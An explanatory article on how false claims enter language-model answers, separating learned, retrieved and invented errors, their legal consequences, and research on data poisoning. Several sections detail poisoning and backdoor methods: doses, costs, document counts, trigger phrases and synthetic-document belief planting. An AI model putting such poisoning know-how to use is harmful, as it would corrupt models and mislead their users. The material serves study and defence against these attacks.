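# How false information enters AI answers and legal claims

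## How a false statement reaches a model's answer

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of existing writing to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use language models to write their answers, and Google uses one to write the AI Overview, the summary it shows above its search results. Some of what these systems write is false. A false statement may come from the text the model was trained on or from a document the system fetched while answering, or it may first appear in the model's answer. All three kinds of error look alike on the screen because each appears as a fluent sentence in an even tone, perhaps with a link beside it. Anyone who wants to correct the error or decide who is responsible for it has to work out where it came from.

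### How a model takes in facts

Models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes text gathered mostly from the web. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it), which is smaller when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

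That formula has no term for truth, so training on a web page with the wrong year for a treaty shifts the weights towards that year, by the same arithmetic as for a correct page.

Few developers publish enough to show the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how its models were trained. The team pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve their mathematics, code and answers to general-knowledge questions, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. At that point a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text, teaches it to answer questions. The team trained the models first on example conversations, then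 on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it let the models produce their own answers and reinforced the ones that scored well.

Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that the company's own crawler collected, licensed datasets, conversations that users allowed the company to use, printed works and text that other models wrote. Because these are categories, an outsider cannot look up whether a particular page was included. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 5, lists removing duplicates and classifying text among the company's cleaning methods. Such methods can remove spam and repeated pages, but they don't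 check whether every statement in the text is true.

After training, a model keeps its weights but not the documents it was trained on, although it can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. No single weight holds a fact. Recall arises from patterns of activity spread across many weights, as *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) explains. A model can also learn a fact and lose it again later in the same training run, as *LMEnt* (2025) describes. According to research that *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews, fine-tuning on questions and answers may mostly teach a model to bring out what it learned in pretraining.

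A model's weights don't contain a list of where each fact came from. A model can write "according to the police" because such phrases are common in its training text, and sometimes the attribution will be right, but the model has no record to check it against. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, had to train a model further to give it something like such a record. They attached a title to every document, then trained the model on questions that led from titles to facts and from facts to titles. Ordinary pretraining has no such step. When a chatbot gives a reference without searching, it generates the reference the same way as the rest of the sentence, one likely token at a time.

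### How retrieval works

Many systems now use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from the web or a database while answering and place them in the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

ChatGPT may search the web without being asked when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can tell it to search. The search terms often differ from the words the user typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the question into one or more narrower queries, sends them to search providers, and may send more after the initial results arrive. It can also use the user's approximate location and saved details from earlier conversations. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a similar step called "query fan-out", in which a question about a lawn full of weeds can trigger simultaneous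 searches for herbicides, chemical-free ways to remove weeds, and ways to prevent them.

The system then runs the search and ranks the results. Google's AI Overviews use the same index and core ranking systems as its ordinary search results. OpenAI ranks pages by several factors intended to favour relevant and reliable information. A system that searches a private collection, such as a law firm's files, may rank text only by its similarity to the question. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which splits documents into chunks of 512 tokens and converts each chunk into a list of numbers representing its content. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the five chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's.

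Closeness measures how similar a passage's topic is to the question's, so a passage with a false answer can be as close as one with the true answer. Giri and colleagues warn that retrieval systems usually treat whatever they fetch as reliable.

The software then adds the chosen passages to the model's input along with the question, without changing the weights. The model still writes its answer token by token, but each prediction now depends on the question, the passages and the answer so far. This makes the answer likely to follow the passages. But retrieval exposes evidence to the model without guaranteeing that the model uses it, as Brink and colleagues put it, and a sentence in the answer may still come from the weights.

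Last, the system attaches citations. Google shows links to pages that support the response, and ChatGPT lets the reader open or preview each source. A link is evidence that the system connected a page with the answer, but the reader has to check whether the page contains the claim. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

### Learned, retrieved or made up

A learned falsehood is a false claim that a model repeats from its training text. A retrieved falsehood is a false claim that it repeats from a document fetched for the answer. A hallucination is a false claim that the model made up and that appears in neither its training text nor a retrieved document.

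Other writers use "hallucination" more broadly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, observe that researchers have no agreed definition, and propose reserving the word for confident wrong answers, whatever their source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge factuality against the world, and hallucination against the model's training text and input. In their example, a model whose training text stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent summer Olympics. After the Paris games that answer is wrong, but it matches the training text, so they do not count it as a hallucination. Their definition is more useful for tracing an error because it refers to text that someone could check, although for most commercial models nobody outside the company can check the training text.

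Suppose that in 2019 safety inspectors investigated an overcrowding complaint against an invented company called Corvane Ferries, found nothing wrong and closed the file. Years later someone asks a chatbot whether Corvane has ever broken its passenger limits, and the chatbot wrongly replies that a court fined the company £40,000 in 2019 for overloading a boat.

The model could have learned the false statement in training. Suppose that in 2020 a local blogger misread the inspectors' notice and wrote that a court had fined the company, and two forums and a travel site copied the story. A crawler collected all four pages, and the model learned the claim from them. Even if the blogger later published a correction, it would not change a model already trained on the original page.

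The false statement could also be a retrieved falsehood. In that case, the training text contained nothing about a fine, but the chatbot searched for "Corvane Ferries overloading fine" and found a page, posted last week, that matched those words closely because it contained the false claim. The inspectors never put their closed file online, so the search found no better page. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject like this, on which little reliable text exists and a search returns mostly unreliable pages.

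Or the model made the sentence up. Its training text contained thousands of sentences about transport companies, courts and fines, and perhaps a handful about Corvane. A year and a round sum are what usually follow in a sentence of this kind, and training tends to reward a plausible guess over a blank. A hallucination can even arrive with a genuine link. If the search did turn up the inspectors' notice and the model then wrote that the inspection had ended in a fine, the cited page is real and the fine is still an invention. (Bang and colleagues call this sort of error intrinsic, because it conflicts with the input.)

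A user can first open the link cited in the answer to help tell whether a false claim was retrieved, learned in training or invented. If the page contains the claim, the model probably retrieved it, though it might have produced the same sentence without the page. If the page doesn't contain the claim, or the answer cited no sources, the sentence came from the model's weights. An ordinary web search can then help show whether the model learned the claim or invented it. If the search finds several pages with the claim that predate the model's training data, that suggests the model learned it. Finding none suggests a hallucination, but only weakly, because pages vanish and training sets include text that was never on the open web.

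A more direct check is possible for a few fully open models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's models and finds the training documents that contain the same wording. They caution against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as support for it. The lack of a match doesn't show that the claim was absent from the training data, because the model may have absorbed it in other words.

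Users often ask the same question again. If the fine is £40,000 the first time, £15,000 the next and absent the third, the model probably learned no specific claim about it and is more likely to have invented the figures. A stable answer is harder to interpret, because a model can repeat an invention as consistently as something it learned. Kim and colleagues make re-asking a formal test by using about ten rewordings of the same question and sorting errors by whether any rewording produces the correct answer. This tests whether the model can produce the correct answer, but it doesn't identify where the false one came from.

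None of these checks establishes whether Corvane paid a fine. The user needs the court's records or the inspectors' file for that. One answer can also combine information from different routes. For example, the accusation might come from a retrieved page and the sum of money from the model itself. The labels therefore apply to individual statements, and an answer may need several.

### Misinformation, disinformation and poisoning

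Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives an example from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. People posted on Facebook that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom they had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Such a post was misinformation even if the person had misread the police figures, and it was also disinformation if they had read the figures correctly and posted it anyway.

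Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text where a model will train on it or retrieve it. Some poisoners plant a trigger, a phrase that sets off the false behaviour whenever a user's prompt contains it. Others supply false documents, which can affect an answer without a trigger. Data poisoning overlaps with disinformation, but either can occur without the other. A propagandist who writes only for human readers is spreading disinformation without trying to influence a model, though a crawler may still carry the text into a training set. A researcher who plants an invented fact in a test model's training data is poisoning that model, but this isn't disinformation because no one is deceived.

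A writer's motive for making a false statement doesn't change the statement's effect on a model's weights, though it can matter a great deal in court, where what a person knew, and when, may decide a case.

### How a false answer becomes a legal matter

Someone may file a chatbot's false statement in court. Suppose a passenger sues Corvane over an injury, and the passenger's lawyer asks a chatbot about the company's record and copies the £40,000 fine into a brief. The lawyer might also ask for precedents and receive a fabricated authority, which is a court decision, statute or quotation that is cited as law but does not exist. In either case, the lawyer has signed a filing that contains a falsehood, and the dispute is about the lawyer's duty to check it. How the chatbot produced the falsehood hardly matters, because looking up the decision or the court record would have exposed it.

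Alternatively, someone harmed by the false answer may sue. Corvane could sue the company that runs the chatbot for defamation, because the chatbot told a stranger that a court had punished Corvane. A user who lost money by relying on a wrong answer could also sue. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false account of the rules on bereavement fares. The origin of the false statement can matter more in these disputes. If the chatbot repeated a web page, the defendant may point out that the page's author made the statement first, a defense that isn't available if the model made it up.

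### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers study these routes in several ways, and each has limits. In a training experiment, they train one copy of a model on false text and another on matching true or neutral text, then compare the answers. Because they control the training text, they can conclude that the false text caused any difference. However, the models are usually small and the researchers choose how much false text to include, so the results do not show what false information a commercial model has already learned.

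Researchers and journalists test public chatbots by inventing a fact, publishing it on a website and asking the chatbots about it. If the fact is specific enough and existed nowhere before, a chatbot that repeats it almost certainly got it from the planted text. This shows that a false statement published online can reach a chatbot's answer, but not how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods that way, particularly when nobody else has written about the subject tested.

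Auditors put a fixed list of questions to public chatbots and count the false answers. This can measure how often a given product failed on those questions in that month, but the rate depends largely on which questions they choose. Unless the auditors also record the sources behind each answer, the count doesn't separate the three routes.

Court records are strong evidence of what someone filed, what the judge found and what penalty followed. They don't reliably show how common false citations are, because a false citation enters the record only when an opponent, a clerk or a judge catches it. No one knows how many pass unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers prepared correctly with the same tools.

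## How much false training text changes a model

Researchers can vary how much false text a model trains on, measured in documents or as a share of all training tokens. In an experiment at New York University, medical misinformation had a measurable effect when it made up one in every 100,000 training tokens.

### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, according to the technology site TechSpot. The paper's supplement says that most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed, an archive of medical research, but a significant number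 came from Common Crawl web pages, which nobody reviews before they appear.

The team attacked some topics and kept others as controls. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write false articles that contradicted accepted medical guidance. They generated 5,000 articles for each attacked topic, averaging 600 tokens each. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

The researchers then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). One was a baseline trained only on the original text, and the other six received a dose of 0.5% or 1% false text. The supplement shows that these doses were shares of all the training text, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on a subject. Each training step used 1,048,576 tokens, of which 5,242 or 10,484 were false on average. Over the full run of 31.4 billion tokens, the lower dose comes to about 157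 million false tokens. A batch of 50,000 articles holds only about 30 million tokens, so a model given the lower dose from one batch would have been trained on each article about five times.

The team tested the models by giving them a few opening words, such as a disease's name followed by "is" or "risks", and letting them continue for at least 30 tokens. Reviewers judged hundreds of these passages for medical harm. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model wrote each passage. The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages on the attacked topics and also, TechSpot reports, on other medical topics.

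The team next looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. Tangermann quotes the calculation in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, the famous 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. That took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which the team generated for $5. Harmful content rose by 4.8%.

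TechSpot reports a different number for the same dose, saying that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The team trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones, trained on 104.7 billion tokens, match the "100 billion" in the 4.8% result. The figure above 7% may therefore belong to the smaller models, for which a dose of 0.001% would be about 314,000 tokens, or some 630 articles. But the two numbers could also describe the same model, because TechSpot presents its figure as a share of answers, whereas the 4.8% is a rise over a clean model.

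A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, says the harmful answers came in response to "adversarial prompts", but the prompts in the supplement are plain openings that any patient might type.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests. These included MedQA, with 1,273 questions from medical board exams, and the 272 clinical-knowledge questions of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. All five tests are multiple choice, and the scoring software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

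Such a score averages over all of medicine, so false claims about vaccines can lower it only through questions that touch on vaccines. If three of the 272 clinical questions did, and the model went from answering all three correctly to answering none, its score would fall by about one percentage point. Picking an option is also easier than writing a paragraph. A model may rank the true option first and still write something false when it continues a sentence freely. Tian and Rizoiu found that models from three families sometimes wrote the planted claim even though they gave the true answer a higher probability. Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's own sentences against a database of medical relationships instead.

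Further training can lower a model's score even when the text is true, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that false text did the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 9 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities, and its MMLU score dropped by 4.39 points. The score of a copy trained on matching true statements dropped almost as far, and the 0.31-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the loss came from the extra training itself, which made the model forget other things.

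### Replacing a fact the model already knows

Alber's team trained its models from scratch. Developers also update existing models through continued pretraining, which is more training of the same kind on newer text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses this method to test how much false text it takes to displace a fact a model has already learned.

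The researchers paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, a cheetah and a tiger for the fastest animal, and 1918 and 1922 for the end of the First World War. They had each version written in several styles, including news, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. Then they continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only text about 52 such subjects. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of that text.

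The researchers define a model's "belief" as a preference between two continuations of the same prompt. For a prompt x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, they calculate

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

A positive result means the model favours the true answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.2. The difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the result is about −0.4, and the model now favours Marseille. The measure can show the model's preference for the true answer weakening before its reply changes. But it compares only two answers, and a model that prefers Marseille to Paris might reply "Lyon", so the team also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and neither.

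With 10% false text, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases, though they may have made some of these mistakes anyway. With 50% false text, they favoured it in 27–33% of cases. At 90% and above, the rate exceeded 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract of *Layer of Truth* reports the 55% figure for 50% false text and above, but the detailed results put it at 90%. Roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false answer, whatever the share of false text, so the models mostly swapped the true answer for the false one and did not become more hesitant.

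The change tended to come suddenly, after long stretches with no apparent effect. When all the training text was false, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate that with roughly 100,000 tokens, but at their setting of 1,024 tokens a step, it is about a million.

Results also depended on the wording of the question. Before the false training, a model asked what rubber object hockey players hit answered "puck" in every format. Afterwards it answered "ball" to a direct question or a true-or-false statement. When the prompt required a yes or no, or a fixed data format, its answer was often malformed, so it had lost some of its ability to follow instructions as well as the fact. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, though they were more likely to reply unclearly than to give the planted answer. Common, concrete facts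 shifted more than specialised ones, which is a little surprising if one expects well-known facts to be better protected.

These doses are far higher than 0.001%, but Churina's team measured the false share of the text about a given set of facts, while Alber's team measured the false share of all the training text. At these heavy doses, scores did fall sharply on one benchmark, HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning.

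### Whether the share or the number of documents matters

Alber and colleagues estimated that their attack on a much larger model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the estimate keeps the share of false text at 0.001%, so the number of articles grows with the training set. If a fixed number of articles is enough, the original 2,000 would still be enough for Llama 2. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the first assumption gives 200,000 articles and the second gives 2,000.

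*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays about the same as models get larger. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for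 a 13-billion-parameter model.

The team got similar results with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. In fine-tuning, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

A false fact is harder to plant than a response to a trigger. Ordinary text rarely if ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it gives the model almost no conflicting examples of what follows the phrase. A claim that Marseille is the capital of France is contradicted by every page that names Paris as the capital, and a bigger crawl brings in more of those pages. For a well-known fact, the share of text on that subject that is false may matter more than the number of false documents or their share of the whole training set. Corvane, the invented ferry company, would be closer to the trigger case. If only a handful of pages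 mention it, a few false ones would meet about as little contradiction in a huge training set as in a small one. Souly and colleagues leave open whether other behaviours need more documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, although it studied a different question. The researchers pretrained models on passages that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The passages contained no trigger. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without these passages did so a little over half the time.

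Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which lets us convert the published shares into approximate amounts of text. The table below lists these amounts for the smallest and largest models, ordered by amount of planted text. Shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approx.) | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
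|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the size of a model's shift tracks the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training text. At a share of 0.001%, the large model shifted nearly four times as far as the small one, and its training text contained 20 times as many planted tokens. Planting 260,000 tokens in the small model's training text had about the same effect as planting 520,000 in the large model's, although the small model's share was ten times as high. Beyond a few million planted tokens, adding more had almost no further effect. The three model sizes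 in between fit this pattern loosely.

This suggests that the number of false passages matters more than their share of the training text, and the result doesn't depend on a trigger. The test isn't clean, because model size changed along with everything else and larger models may learn more from each example. Which carmaker is better is also a matter of opinion, so the planted answer didn't have to overcome a settled one in the rest of the training text. The team also used only 40 short passages for each pair of companies, so even at the lowest dose, the largest model's training text repeated each passage hundreds of times.

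Two other experiments from 2026 measured how a model's belief in a false fact changed with the amount of text about it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, rose to 0.28 with 100, and rose only to 0.32 with 500. Tian and Rizoiu found a steeper rise at higher counts. After 500 statements that a country had the wrong capital, their two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000 statements, both chose the false one every time. The levels aren't comparable, because the experiments measure belief differently and a bare statement is much shorter than a document. Still, the results make it unlikely that one number of documents, such as 250, applies to every kind of false claim.

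The corrupted share of the training data is a natural measure when the concern is a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the corrupted share of their training tokens, ε, increased. The relative rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was approximately Cε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The corrupted text did not consist of false facts, so the formula can't predict when a model will repeat a particular claim.

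### How much survives fine-tuning

People mostly use fine-tuned models, and the last column of the table shows how much fine-tuning can reduce the effect of planted text. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose. The largest kept less than 15%, and it kept none when the planted passages lacked question-and-answer labels.

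In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that false training text still had a measurable effect after two rounds of fine-tuning. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were invented conversations. Some of these conversations promoted one product over another, and others contained false factual comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After fine-tuning, the largest model still produced the false claim that Texas is smaller than California. TechSpot reports that fine-tuning on instructions also failed to repair the Alber team's models.

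These results are mixed, and the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Zhang's dose of 100 million tokens was about twice Graf's largest, and the two experiments used different claims and fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the gibberish trigger persisted at a dose of 0.001%, but this doesn't establish that false beliefs last at that dose. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic fine-tuning, though their language-switching trigger weakened slowly under further clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a more complex triggered behaviour had almost disappeared by the end of fine-tuning at doses of 0.01% and below.

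### From research models to commercial ones

Later experiments extend the basic finding to larger models, but mostly by continuing to train existing ones. Tian and Rizoiu's largest model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, it picked the false capital in 95.8% of direct tests. Training a finished model on targeted false text is easier than getting the same text into the original training set and having its effect last until the end of training. The largest model that researchers pretrained from scratch on false claims had 7 billion parameters. Alber's longest run used 104.7 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the 5.9 trillion used to train Olmo 3.

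The planted claims were also more controlled than most misinformation. Researchers chose a claim, wrote many consistent versions of it, and usually either kept out the opposing claim or included it in a known proportion. False stories on the web change as people retell them, and other pages dispute them. But the clean models in these comparisons weren't free of errors either. Even PubMed contains advice that later research has overturned, so Alber's baseline model had learned from some incorrect medical advice.

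None of these studies shows that planted text changed a commercial model in use. Tian and Rizoiu say they aren't suggesting that any deployed model trained on the posts they used. To show such a change, someone would need to find the false text in the model's training data and compare the model with a copy trained without that text. Outsiders lack the training data, and a second training run would cost about as much as the first.

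## How far a learned falsehood spreads

A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it only when someone asks about it, or it may also use the claim in tasks that don't mention it. Suppose a chatbot learned in training the false story that Corvane Ferries was fined £40,000, and an insurance broker asks it to estimate the company's premium. If the story raises the estimate, the broker gets a wrong number, and the answer may not mention the fine, so the broker may have no false statement to check.

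### What counts as believing

In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. One direct question is a weak test of belief, because a model can learn to complete one sentence and nothing more. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a stricter standard called belief depth, which is how closely a model treats a planted fact like the facts it learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and stands by it when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements.

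The team planted 24 false facts by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. The facts fell into four grades of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The second grade consisted of false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third consisted of technical claims that sound right to a non-expert, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last consisted of flagrantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

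For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news stories, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true, with supporting details and consequences. The documents were about 500 tokens each, so each set came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80. That is far more text about one claim than most rumours on the web could supply. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, usually on one fact at a time. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the planted subject in answers to questions only distantly related to it.

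For comparison, the team put each false fact in the prompt of an unmodified model, using the most convincing of 20 versions. They also edited the weights of other copies directly, which did poorly throughout.

### Use, challenge and internal activity

One planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, a discovery the documents credited to a Dr Elena Marconi. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the model recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The model with the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In practical tasks such as writing code, the fine-tuned models consistently used the false facts they had learned, except for the flagrant ones. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often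 in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

The researchers then warned each model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage containing the planted claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the false facts persisted. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. After the warning, a model trained on the opposite result still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debates, the models' replies often defended the false claims with details from the planted documents.

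Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to look for contradictions and let it generate up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It reversed its position in at most 10% of cases. When the planted claim was that bakers use 450 °F for cakes, the model's reasoning identified 350 °F as the common advice but still ended at 450 °F.

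The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to label statements true or false. The probe mostly labelled the planted claims true and the facts they had replaced false, except for the most flagrant claims. A stricter probe could still tell most planted falsehoods from real knowledge, but it missed the most plausible ones. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which used words such as "surprising" unusually often, rather than doubt in the model.

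### Why plausible falsehoods hold and flagrant ones break

Planting a false answer worked better when the model already gave that answer more probability before the planting. This initial probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A false claim about an event after the training text ended has almost no existing knowledge to overcome. But the inverse square law of gravity appears throughout a model's training text, in material on orbits, tides and spacecraft, and training on documents about one false law leaves much of that knowledge in place.

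Whether a model treated a false claim as true depended on the question. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also tended to reject the flagrant claims when shown full accounts of the true and false versions together. They were less likely to reject the plausible claims in either test, and those are also the claims a human reader is least likely to recognise as false.

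The variety of the documents also mattered. When the team replaced the 40,000 documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used the claim much less in related tasks. Varied documents spread the claim further, probably because they connect it to more of what the model has learned. The sources' apparent authority made little difference, since replacing real institutions with invented ones, or removing them, hardly changed the results. A rumour that people retell, explain and apply may therefore spread further in a model than one that many sites copy word for word, which may teach it little more than the sentence itself.

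### Documents openly marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning label would stop a model from learning a false claim. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the flagrant claims but had little or no effect on the others. A third notice, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

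The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that the document was false. During training, though, the model only has to predict the text, which still states the false claim after the warning. The experiment doesn't show that published fact-checks fail in the same way, because they usually explain at length what is true and these warnings did not.

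One approach did stop the model from giving the false answers. The team trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, then tested it without the instruction. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction gave only partial protection when it was placed at the top of a document instead of a conversation.

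### Facts that exist only in the prompt

A false fact given only in the prompt can at first look as deeply held as one learned in training. In the same experiments, prompted models readily used the fact in related tasks, and the standard probe mostly labelled it true, but many of the models dropped it when challenged. Given the same warning as the Kansas model, its prompted counterpart answered that voters had defeated the amendment, which was the real result and was still stored in its weights.

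Sutradhar and Roger report a similar pattern in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and gave the model tasks that depended on it. When the untrained model went along with the fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source, with a phrase such as "the provided facts state", which gives a reader a chance to question the source. In another test, they told the model twice that reliable references contradicted the false fact. It kept asserting the fact after both objections in 0.6% of conversations, or about two in 320.

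Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, using documents about thousands of other false facts. The model kept to new false facts in 47% of those conversations, and in 55% after further training that penalised it for mentioning the prompt. That further training targeted almost the same behaviour that the belief score measures, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source without believing the fact any more deeply. The belief rates they reported for different numbers of documents per fact also concern new facts in the prompt, not the 40 facts in the training documents.

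A fine-tuned model might be playing a part as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs planted with synthetic documents may be role-play or may depend on context, and that they are as hard to check as a model's other beliefs. Slocum's team told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put both models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up the false fact much more often than the fine-tuned one did, at least for the technical claims and the false versions of earlier events. The fine-tuned model was therefore doing something different from pretending on request, though the test can't rule out every kind of context dependence.

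### Effects on unrelated things

Training a model on one false fact can also make it more likely to accept other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked each copy whether various named things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities it gave the two words. They had invented some of the names, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave these invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real, while the fine-tuned copies gave them 34%.

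The copies still rated real things as real with the same confidence, and the probability they assigned to well-known fictions such as Hogwarts being real rose only from 0.2% to 6%. So the damage was mostly limited to names that were new to the model. A chatbot with this weakness might be more likely to treat a non-existent company or court case as real when a user mentions it. However, the experiment did not include copies trained on similar documents about true facts, so the cause could be the narrow training rather than the falsehoods.

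### A guessing game about capitals

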